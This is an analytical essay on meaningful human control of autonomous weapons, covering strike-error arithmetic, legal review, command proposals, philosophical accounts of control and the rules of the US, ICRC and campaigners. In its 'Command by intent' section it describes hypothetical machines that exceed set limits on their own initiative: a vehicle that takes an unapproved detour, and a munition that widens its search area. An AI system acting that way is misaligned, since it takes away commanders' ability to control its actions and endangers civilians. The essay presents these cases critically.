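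### How many strikes go wrong

Suppose a commander sends four munitions to search 100 square kilometres of farmland for tanks. The area contains 200 harvesters or similar machines, two per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of them for tanks. The munitions examine every machine once and find no real tanks. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the limits interact.

The expected number of mistaken identifications is the area multiplied by the density of look-alikes and the error rate:

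100 km² × 2 machines per km² × 0.01 = 2

The expected number of wrong strikes is slightly lower, about 1.9, because the software will occasionally misclassify five or more machines as tanks, but there are only four munitions to hit them.

The table shows what happens if the commander changes one limit at a time, and if the software is much worse than expected.

| Plan | Wrong strikes at 1% error | At 10% error | At 100% error |
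|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 100 km², 200 machines, four munitions | 1.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Smaller area: 10 km², 20 machines, four munitions | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Fewer munitions: 100 km², 200 machines, one munition | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Cleared area: 100 km², two machines left, four munitions | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

If the 1% figure is right, searching a smaller area prevents more wrong strikes than sending a single munition. If nobody knows the error rate, the last column matters most, and searching a smaller area doesn't change it, because 20 machines are still more than enough for four munitions to hit.

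However bad the software is, the number of wrong strikes can't exceed the number of munitions or the number of look-alikes, whichever is smaller. A commander who doesn't trust the error rate should limit the number of strikes or remove the civilian objects. Shrinking the search area lowers this maximum only once the area contains fewer look-alikes than there are munitions, which in this example would mean searching less than two square kilometres.

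Limiting the number of munitions is also more dependable than clearing the area. A crew can count the munitions on its launcher, but clearing the area requires finding every harvester and keeping others out. An automatic gun with a full magazine can engage many more targets than a munition that destroys itself, so its users would have to set a limit on the number of engagements.

A maximum number of strikes does not set a maximum number of deaths, since one munition could hit a crowded bus. The commander also has to consider the size of the warhead and how many people might be in a target struck by mistake.

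The calculation treats each mistake as independent. Suppose instead that fog makes the software mistake every machine for a tank, and that there is fog on 1% of launches. The average error rate is still 1%, but the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.04 per launch. Nothing goes wrong on 99 launches out of 100, and on the other one all four munitions hit harvesters. This is the failure that the commander most needs to prevent, and it is hard to see from the low average, but a launch still can't cause more than four wrong strikes.

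Limiting the duration of the search gives fewer vehicles time to appear, as the earlier comparison of a short and a long launch showed, and reduces the number of times the munitions scan the same vehicle. If the software has a 1% chance of mistaking a harvester for a tank on each scan, and the scans are independent, it has an 18% chance of making that mistake at least once in 20 scans. If the harvester's shape causes the error, further scans will make less difference.

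### Testing, legal review and planning

Armed forces can reduce their uncertainty about the error rate by testing the weapon, but much depends on developers' earlier decisions. Human control starts with the code, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. If developers train the software on unrepresentative images, it may repeatedly misidentify the same kinds of object. Developers also decide which limits a commander can set. A commander cannot restrict a search to five kilometres if the weapon has no such setting, so Boulanin and colleagues consider the ability to restrict its use the most basic design requirement.

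Tests have to measure the errors that would endanger civilians. A program that finds 99% of tanks could still mistake many harvesters for tanks. Armed forces also hold user trials, in which the intended operators work with the system. These trials can reveal that a form of supervision the engineers planned doesn't work in practice, while there is still time to change it.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, lawyers can't answer this without knowing where people will use it and how they will supervise it. The lawyers might approve a munition for the open sea but not for towns, or approve it only for use with a working data link. Boulanin and colleagues want lawyers to advise engineers during development, since a legal requirement for human intervention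 affects the design of the screen and controls.

Commanders then apply these general limits to a particular operation. They set the search area, target categories and duration, and write the rules of engagement. Just Security argues that such decisions can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that operators in some ways have less control than anyone else involved. The Patriot crews' experience supports this view, because decisions about modes and training had left them little chance to recognise a mistake.

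Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless insist that people's involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. For example, engineers can estimate how often the software mistakes a harvester for a tank, but they don't know how many harvesters will be in the search area during a particular attack.

### Where the limits fail

Civilians can enter the area after the commander has set its boundary. If the harvest begins or refugees take a new road, the munitions may stay within every limit and still encounter far more civilian vehicles than anyone expected. Exclusion zones are easier to enforce at sea or in the air than in a populated area, where people may not hear a warning or may have nowhere to go. Civilians who stay keep their legal protection, so a warning doesn't relieve the commander of the duty to consider them.

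Target profiles can be too broad because sensors measure physical features, while the lawfulness of an attack often depends on what people are doing. A profile based on heat, weight and tracks might fit a tank, an excavator and a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Adding the shape of a turret to the profile could spare the excavator, but a munition using it might then fail to recognize tanks under camouflage nets, and it would still strike the crew trying to surrender.

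Commanders can also give a weapon a list of schools, hospitals and other places it must not strike. Such a list is only as accurate as the records used to compile it. American intelligence data still labelled the school in Minab as a military target, so a list based on the same data might have omitted it. An enemy who learns about a list or a boundary can exploit it, for example by parking tanks just beyond the search area.

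The software may perform worse in the field than in tests. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it. The figure indicates how well the object fits what the software has learned, not the probability that a truck is there. In conditions like those of its training, the figure may be close to that probability. But the enemy could deceive the software with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or fog could make it classify every vehicle as a truck.

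A software update may change how a well-tested weapon behaves. According to Just Security, substantially altered systems may need a new legal review, but it can be hard to tell which alterations are substantial. A small adjustment that helps the software find camouflaged tanks might also make it more likely to mistake other objects for tanks. If this raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the original plan in the example would produce about four wrong strikes instead of 1.9, even though the commander hadn't changed any limits. Armed forces could reduce this danger by repeating the tests after every update and using the old version until the new one passes.

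Human Rights Watch (2020) objects more generally that nobody could program robots in advance for the infinite number of unexpected situations they might meet in battle. This is a good argument against relying on the weapon to respond correctly to each situation. It is less convincing against a fixed maximum number of munitions, because a commander who sends only four knows there will be at most four wrong strikes, even without foreseeing what will go wrong.

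However, limiting the number of strikes doesn't establish whether any of them is justified. Human Rights Watch and the group Article 36 both regard proportionality as more than a calculation. Someone has to judge it, and whether doing so before launch satisfies the moral demand for human control is a separate question.

### Devitt's advance control directives

Some writers want to replace the idea of controlling a weapon with the idea of commanding it. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposed commanders' responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control. Two later proposals, both called "meaningful human command", describe what a commander would tell the machine.

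Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with systems that act too quickly or too slowly for people to supervise well. A cyber defence may react before anyone notices an attack, while an underwater drone may do so little for weeks that its supervisors stop paying attention. A large swarm may do too many things at once for people to follow.

Her solution is based on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Similarly, a commander would sign an *advance control directive* to govern a system when people can't communicate with it or intervene.

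Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulations with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones, so that they could think about each decision at a human pace. Devitt suggests that the resulting directive should cover nine matters:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it may operate
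- the missions it may carry out
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged system
- the records it must keep for later investigation

The machine would collect current information, compare it with the situations in the directive and carry out one of the authorised responses. It would record its actions and report them once contact resumed. The commander would remain responsible, but Devitt argues that this is fair only if nobody withheld relevant facts before the commander signed. More senior officers would normally also have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

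A signed directive would put in one document the limits that might otherwise be scattered among manuals, test reports and orders. After a wrongful strike, investigators could use it to see what the commander had known and authorised.

The most serious reason to doubt that this would work comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve important outcomes. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations can't cover every combination of illness and treatment. War could be even harder to plan for, because an enemy deliberately creates situations the planners didn't consider.

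Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to functions that people can plan for, and that they won't change their minds about what was agreed. This is persuasive for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of her less controversial examples, but much weaker for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians, where the directive would have to cover far more situations. A machine that can't change its mind might also carry out the directive after the reasons for it had disappeared. And a commander's directive would put other people at risk without their agreement, whereas patients decide about their own bodies.

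### Command by intent

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the machine more freedom. The proposal is based on mission command, a practice in many Western armed forces in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, and leave subordinates to work out how. The human commander would specify the mission's purpose, the desired result, the acceptable risk, the constraints and the events that the machine must report. The machine would plan and carry out the task, adapt to changes and, in some cases, divide the work among other machines.

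Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine that understands the commander's aim could keep operating after an enemy jams its link, and could act faster than one under constant control.

In a fictional example, an unarmed vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

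The vehicle slows down because it is raising too much dust. This adds only 2–3%, so it informs the commander and continues. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through immediately and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves the decision, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

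Hepworth and colleagues present this as the sort of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. The decision was probably right for the patient, but it reveals the main weakness of their proposal as a way to control weapons, because the machine exceeded its authority when nobody could stop it.

Suppose a commander sets a munition to search for tanks within five kilometres and to request approval before going further. The munition loses contact and finds no tanks, so its software extends the search to seven kilometres, treating the commander's aim of stopping the enemy advance as justification. This nearly doubles the search area, which could now include a village. The commander might approve the wider search a few minutes later, but the munition could already have struck someone by then.

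Hepworth and colleagues could answer that they want machines to act within tested and certified bounds, and that the 5% figure was never a prohibition. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander but didn't specify what to do if it couldn't. Yet they describe the detour as "originally unapproved" and beyond the limit the commander had set. A human driver might have been equally unsure what the order meant, but armies can train and discipline people who misuse their initiative. Armies can retrain or withdraw a machine, but they can't deter it with the threat of punishment.

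Commanders could avoid this confusion by separating limits the machine must never exceed from events it only has to report. The vehicle could treat the 5% as a reason to send a message. The munition would need a fail-safe that ended its search at five kilometres and that the software interpreting the commander's intent could not switch off.

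## Whether control can be meaningful without live oversight

A commander who sets a timer and a boundary limits what a munition can do. It is harder to say whether the commander controls a strike that happens an hour later, when nobody can intervene. Philosophers disagree about this partly because they use "control" to mean different things. Some mean a power that a person can exercise during the attack, while others mean a relation between people's reasons and the weapon's behaviour, which could hold even if nobody were watching.

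### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the idea of control as a relation. It draws on the debate on free will, in which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a fear of open spaces may see the reason to help someone in the street but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but the process is not her own. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin are still responsible for the result, because they chose to decide that way.

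Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking:* the system, including the people and equipment in it, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them.
- *Tracing:* at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

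Tracking depends on how a system would behave in different circumstances. If a commander would call off a strike because children were at the target, the system tracks that reason only if it would also hold fire. A run of good results does not prove that it would, since the software may rely on the wrong feature, like the program that seemed to recognise tanks but was recognising the weather. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, and accept that someone has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

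Tracing can lead back to a decision made long before the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is still responsible for choosing to drink. One person must also understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. If programmers know a weapon's faults but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets this condition.

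Neither tracking nor tracing requires a stop button. Tracking requires the whole system to behave differently when the relevant facts or reasons change. A stop button is one way to achieve this, but a sensor that recognised children or a fence that kept them out could also do so. A button may not help if the operator doesn't know when to press it. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people can also be responsible without having had the power to bring about a different outcome. Tracing requires someone to have understood the weapon, which is possible even if nobody can call it back.

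Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they also doubt Mark Roorda's suggestion that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will keep sufficient control. A procedure can require a general to weigh many factors without ensuring that the general is able to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how much training its operators have.

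Some researchers conclude that a weapon that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, such as a present-day battlefield where civilians and fighters mix, would not be under meaningful human control. In simpler surroundings it might be, much as separate lanes could make up for a self-driving car's inability to deal with cyclists.

Under their account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack has control over the attack, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons. A commander who wanted to spare civilians but misjudged the same weapon could lack control over it. This may seem odd, but it makes sense if control is what makes people blameworthy, since nobody would excuse the deliberate attack for lack of control. It also means that a rule requiring control cannot replace the rules that protect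 civilians.

### Wood's case for control without oversight

In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch. He assumes that they act in good faith and know how to use the weapon, and that its software does not keep learning in the field.

Wood first objects that strict definitions settle the question in advance. If control means that a person must direct or oversee each attack as it happens, no off-the-loop weapon can be under control, so requiring control would in effect ban such weapons. Wood calls this "a ban in disguise". The requirement would also rule out some missile and cyber defences that have to act faster than people can, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

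Human Rights Watch and the group Article 36 openly asked for a ban, as Wood acknowledges, so it is hardly disguised. A definition is not wrong merely because it has the consequence its supporters wanted. The point about existing defences is stronger, but it applies only to the strictest readings of human control, which few people now defend. Most supporters of human control accept, for example, that a Phalanx crew has enough control because it can switch the gun off.

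Wood relies on decisions people make beforehand instead of live oversight. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. By choosing the place, time, sensors, target features and warhead, people shape every later strike without being present for any of them. For instance, a weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a block of flats. Each further limit narrows what the weapon might do and brings its behaviour closer to what its user intends.

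Wood calls a system that people use in this way "will-extending". Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that can do it. The soldier knows that the weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and launches it at night to make this less likely. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood still considers it to have been under control. He argues by comparison that a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside, controls the grenade but not everything that follows.

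People use a "will-offloading" system to avoid making the judgement themselves. Wood's main example is decision-support software that recommends targets. Officers affected by automation bias may approve whatever it recommends and become what he calls "meat-robots pressing buttons". A person is then in the loop for every strike without controlling any of them. The user of an off-the-loop weapon, by contrast, has to think about the targets, bystanders and limits before launching it.

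This distinction explains well what would be wrong with the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described. But Wood compares the careful use of weapons with the careless use of software. An officer could study a recommended target for two hours, and a hurried commander could launch a munition into a search area that planning software had proposed. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision-support software weakens people's judgement. The important difference is therefore whether a person made the judgement, not whether the machine fires or only recommends.

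### The thermostat

Wood's criticism of tracking starts with the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and it switches the heating and cooling on and off without further instructions. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood then has a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat.

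Wood also imagines a cleverer thermostat, because critics might object that an ordinary one is merely automatic. This one learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. On the day of his colleague's visit, Wood wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Even if he could change the settings only early in the morning, he would say that he had forgotten his colleague's needs, not that he had lost control.

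He concludes that tracking requires too much of machines, which cannot respond to reasons and have no legal duties, as he also argues when discussing distinction. He adds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally, and that a shooter does not lose control because a gust of wind moves the bullet.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. The system they say must respond includes people, and it can respond without the machine understanding anything. They compare tracking to the way the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. If Wood remembers the visit and turns up the heating, he and the thermostat together track the colleague's needs, although the thermostat alone does not. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven invited the criticism when they objected that autonomous weapons "cannot track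 the reasoning required by international law", which reads like a requirement for the machine itself.

The thermostat is also a poor guide to weapons that kill people. A room cools slowly, and the colleague can ask for more heat, borrow the sweater or leave. Someone standing beside a target has no chance to object, and nobody can undo the strike. Whatever the weapon's user fails to foresee can therefore do much more harm, though this does not prove that the user has less control than the thermostat's owner.

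A more serious difference is that a thermostat measures what its owner cares about, the temperature, while a weapon's sensors cannot measure whether a strike is lawful. If a targeted radar moves next to a school, its signal stays the same, but the commander may no longer have a reason to attack it.

Now suppose that in the office example Wood sets the thermostat at eight o'clock, cannot change it afterwards, and learns only at ten that his colleague is coming. He hasn't forgotten anything, so his negligence no longer explains the cold room. He controlled the setting, but it is hard to see how he controls the temperature at the meeting.

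Wood could correctly reply that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they start, but his argument then contains two standards of control. Under the first, which he applies to the person firing into the air, almost anyone who deliberately uses a weapon controls it, so requiring control excludes very little. The second, which he sets out elsewhere, requires users to know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and to set suitable limits. The person firing into the air fails this stricter standard, and a commander who launches a long search over a busy town might too. The second standard is the one worth defending, and it makes control depend on how predictable the surroundings are.

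### Miller's case for an override

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Miller (2025) argues that states should prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation. Like Wood, he denies that machines make moral decisions. Machines can only follow rules about physical features that stand in for moral rules, such as an instruction to shoot at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms if no other bipeds are close by. Miller doubts that any such list of features will reliably match the moral rule. Unlike chess players, whose board and rules stay fixed, people in war have to keep reinterpreting what necessity and proportionality require.

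Wood and Miller therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same premise, that a machine cannot judge. Wood attributes the whole judgement to the person who launched the machine, while Miller wants someone who can judge to remain able to intervene. To justify a prohibition, Miller also has to show that nobody could make the necessary judgement before launch, which is plausible for fighting in cities but not everywhere armies fight.

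Miller prefers weapons that need a person's approval when they can do the task well enough. When they can't, he thinks supervised weapons may be acceptable in three situations.

| Situation | What a person can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that staff can review one by one | Override each strike during a built-in delay | Staff have enough time and information for a sound judgement |
| An attack by very many enemies at once, such as a large force of fighter aircraft | Stop the weapon before or during the engagement, but not judge each attacker | A human operator could not defend against the attack without the machine |
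| One urgent attacker with civilians nearby | Press the override, but without time for an informed judgement | The attacker would otherwise kill a massive number of innocent people |

Miller regards the cases of the large attack and the urgent attacker as moral dilemmas, and claims only that using the weapon could be justified, depending on what is at stake.

The case of the urgent attacker creates a problem for his prohibition. The operator has a button but, much like the person with the light bulb, cannot know whether to press it. Any justification for using the weapon has to come from what the commanders knew and decided beforehand, which is the kind of control Wood describes. The button might still help if the weapon plainly malfunctioned, but it does not enable the operator to make an informed judgement about the strike.

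Miller also relies on limits set in advance. He thinks a weapon with software that learns could remain under meaningful control if, for example, it did not learn during missions, had little firepower and a short range, and operated far from civilians.

On Miller's account, someone can be held responsible for a strike even if no one could override the weapon. He argues that analysts, operators and commanders can be jointly responsible because each knowingly contributes to a shared aim, and that armed forces can write such joint duties into their jobs. He also holds leaders responsible if they deploy a weapon they know to be unpredictable and it causes unjust harm. This reasoning also applies to off-the-loop weapons.

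Miller's most practical argument is that it is very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. Jamming can make an override useless, and a radio link can reveal a munition's position, but a commander can leave the link unused when it is dangerous. Cost and weight are better reasons to omit an override, especially from small munitions that strike quickly. Miller himself distinguishes autonomy in design from autonomy in use, so even if every munition had an override, he would still have to decide whether a commander who expects jamming may launch one.

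### Three functions and five levels of control

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start with what control is for and assign people three functions. As a fail-safe, a person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. As a focus of accountability, a person meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon's action is unlawful. As a moral agent, a person rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

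Amoroso and Tamburrini believe that a single formula for every weapon would be too lax for some and too strict for others, so they proposed the "if-then" rules mentioned earlier. They use five levels of human control, adapted from Noel Sharkey. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, also argues that people can control military AI in various ways, and that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of them.

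| Level | Division of work | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | For targets that people identified during planning, or in places such as deserts and the high seas when no civilians are there |
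| 4 | Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort | For purely defensive systems such as Phalanx |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks targets within limits that people set beforehand | Only if the area and time are so narrow that people have in effect chosen the targets |

States would have to agree on each exception to levels 1 and 2. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would count against an exception, because it makes a weapon less predictable.

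Amoroso and Tamburrini allow only a narrow exception at level 5, as Britain's Brimstone missile illustrates. They accept a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen that line. But Brimstone can also search a "kill box" and strike what it finds there. Because the missile cannot loiter, the operator needs good reason to expect targets in the box, but nobody has chosen the particular vehicles. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not exempt it.

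An earlier version of the Brimstone missile had to search for targets itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. The request shows that an armed force saw a practical difference between choosing an area for the missile to search and choosing the target. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, so the older missile was not necessarily unlawful.

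The three functions are not equally strong reasons for live oversight. A fail-safe needs someone who can intervene, but the Patriot crews showed how unreliable people can be in that role. Accountability needs someone who knew the risks and accepted them, which a person can do before launch.

The demand for a moral agent is the hardest to assess because it depends on how specific the decision has to be. A commander can decide beforehand to kill the crew of any enemy radar in an area. But if someone has to consider the particular crew that the weapon finds, a decision made before launch will rarely be enough, and a supervisor who merely lets a strike go ahead may not have made the required decision either.

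### When reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking requires a system to respond appropriately to the relevant reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons often fail to identify one best response. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may have good reasons for each without either being better. The careers are not exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice. This differs from ordinary uncertainty because more information may not settle the choice.

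Kozlovski gives the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could score each factor and calculate an answer, but combining the scores would require a common unit that does not exist.

Supporters of tracking have proposed several ways to decide which reasons a system should follow. It could consider only good reasons, stay within explicit moral boundaries, or rank reasons by how closely they influence its behaviour. Kozlovski replies that good reasons within clear boundaries can still leave a choice open, and that a numerical ranking assumes a unit of measurement that is missing.

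Tracing also becomes harder. If software selects one of two acceptable targets and an officer approves its recommendation, the officer may be able to explain why that target was acceptable but not why it was preferable to the other.

In war, this problem is likely to arise in judgments of proportionality, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a munition finds two radars. Destroying one would open a safe route for many aircraft but probably kill two people in the house next door. Destroying the other would help fewer aircraft and endanger no civilians. Both strikes might be lawful, and a careful person could choose either.

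If software chose between the two radars by comparing scores, nobody would have made that choice. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option. A live operator watching both radars could make that commitment, but would have only seconds to do so. A commander could make it before launch by ruling out any radar within 200 metres of a house.

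Kozlovski's objection therefore counts against letting software do the weighing, whether or not anyone supervises it. A weaker form of tracking could withstand the objection. It would require the system to stay within the options that people's reasons allow, and a person would choose among them.

### The same munition over a desert and a town

Suppose a commander has a munition like the original Harpy, which searches for air-defence radars for two hours and which nobody can recall. In one operation, the radars stand in an empty desert that a drone surveyed that morning. In another, the enemy has driven the same radars into a town and moves them every hour.

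| What is near the radar when the munition finds it | Would the commander want the strike? | Does the munition strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Desert: only the radar's crew | Yes | Yes |
| Desert: herders who have just camped there | No | Yes |
| Town: an empty car park | Yes | Yes |
| Town: a school during lessons | No | Yes |
| Town: the same school at night | Perhaps | Yes |

The munition strikes every time because it responds only to the radar's signal. In the desert, the commander has good grounds to think that, for two hours, the reasons for attacking will hold whenever the signal is present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could therefore count that launch as controlled, provided the commander understood the munition and accepted responsibility. In the town, tracking would fail for any commander who wanted to spare civilians.

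Wood would also accept that the commander controls the desert launch. In the town case, he could say that a commander who knew the danger still controlled the munition but used it unlawfully. By his more demanding standard, a commander who could not foresee the radars' locations would also lack control.

Miller would prohibit both launches because nobody can override the munition. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally reject both. Even in a desert without civilians, they want a person to approve any attack on a target with people in it, and they want more control over a munition that can loiter. They might make an exception if the area and time were so narrow that the commander had in effect chosen the particular radars. Kozlovski does not propose a rule for such weapons, but the town involves many more choices than the desert that reasons do not settle, such as whether destroying a radar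 at night is worth the damage to the school.

None of these accounts provides a good defence of the launch into the town, so in practice they differ mainly on the desert case. A treaty's wording would still matter, because if it required only "control", a government could use Wood's looser standard to argue that the launch into the town met the requirement, even if other rules forbade it.

The disagreement about the desert is partly over how much a person can foresee. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unforeseen change makes the strike wrong in one of every 1,000 launches into the desert and 200 of every 1,000 into the town. An override that worked 80% of the time would prevent 160 wrong strikes per 1,000 launches in the town, but fewer than one in the desert, so a commander might reasonably do without an override in the desert but not in the town.

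Miller could reasonably argue that a simple, general prohibition is harder to abuse, since a government can easily describe a place as empty when it is not. Wood does not address this risk in his argument, because he assumes that the people using the weapon act in good faith.

The concern about moral agency also remains in an empty desert, because the radar has a crew. In Wood's view, the commander decided to risk killing the crew by launching the munition, as gunners do when they shell a position. Amoroso and Tamburrini want someone to confirm the attack after the munition has found the crew, when that person might see that they are wounded or surrendering. If the enemy operated the radar remotely and nobody was near it, this objection would not apply, and the case for allowing a launch without live oversight would be strongest.

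## What states and the Red Cross have put into rules

No treaty specifies how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. The United States has had its own rules since 2012. The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots have each proposed what a treaty should contain, and in September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a non-binding text. All four call for human control or judgement, but they differ on what people must control and know, and on whether people must be able to stop the weapon.

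### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version and appears to be the latest. Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify which levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous phrase in the revision.

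The rule allows weapons that nobody can recall after launch, because a commander can exercise judgement beforehand. If a weapon cannot finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, it must end the engagement or request an operator's input before continuing. The directive also largely keeps the 2012 requirements for operators' screens and controls.

Much of the directive concerns approval. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three officials at the same level must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approval. This requirement partly addresses the danger that an update will make a tested weapon behave differently.

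Two large groups of weapons don't need this review. The first is supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. The second is semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a model of tank is too general to count. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

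Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "semi-autonomous" roughly matches "in the loop". The match is only rough because the American category includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that pilots use tactics that make the missile unlikely to find other targets. Nobody approves the strike again after such a missile finds a target.

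The directive makes senior officials accountable for a weapon before it is built, which few other rules do. But it doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon or require the officials to publish what level of judgement they considered appropriate.

### The Red Cross's two bans

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wanted limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of all others, and on the situations where they are used, for example allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

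The ICRC's delegate has since said that people must control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's last session. People can exercise much of this control by setting limits before launch, as Wood argues, but the limits have to suit the specific attack.

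The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the group's July draft a good basis for negotiations but asked for two additions, one of which was a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers and civilians. It also feared that police forces would use them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups or criminals would get hold of them.

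The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These are unlikely to have become civilian objects by the time a weapon finds them, unlike a bus carrying soldiers. The restriction therefore suits weapons whose sensors can recognise an object but not what people are using it for. It would limit armed forces fairly little, because they could still attack a bridge or a bus with a weapon that a person aims.

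The ban on targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths in some attacks. In Wood's example of the command centre, a drone that recognised uniforms and weapons would kill fewer civilians than a bomb. The ban would rule out the drone and might leave the attacker with the bomb. The ICRC could reply that few attacks are confined to one well-studied building, and that a weapon built for such cases would soon be used in others.

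### What campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. States would have to keep meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. In a 2019 outline of such a treaty, the campaign said that operators should understand their surroundings, how the weapon works and what it might identify as a target, and should have time to deliberate. It listed the ability to intervene after activation as one technical feature that can strengthen control. This is less strict than ICRAC's demand for an abort mechanism in every attack.

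Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March 2026 that accountability depends on meaningful human control. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement on the part of the draft that covers legal reviews, testing and training, the campaign asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" because it wanted those measures to become obligations themselves.

### The expert group's draft

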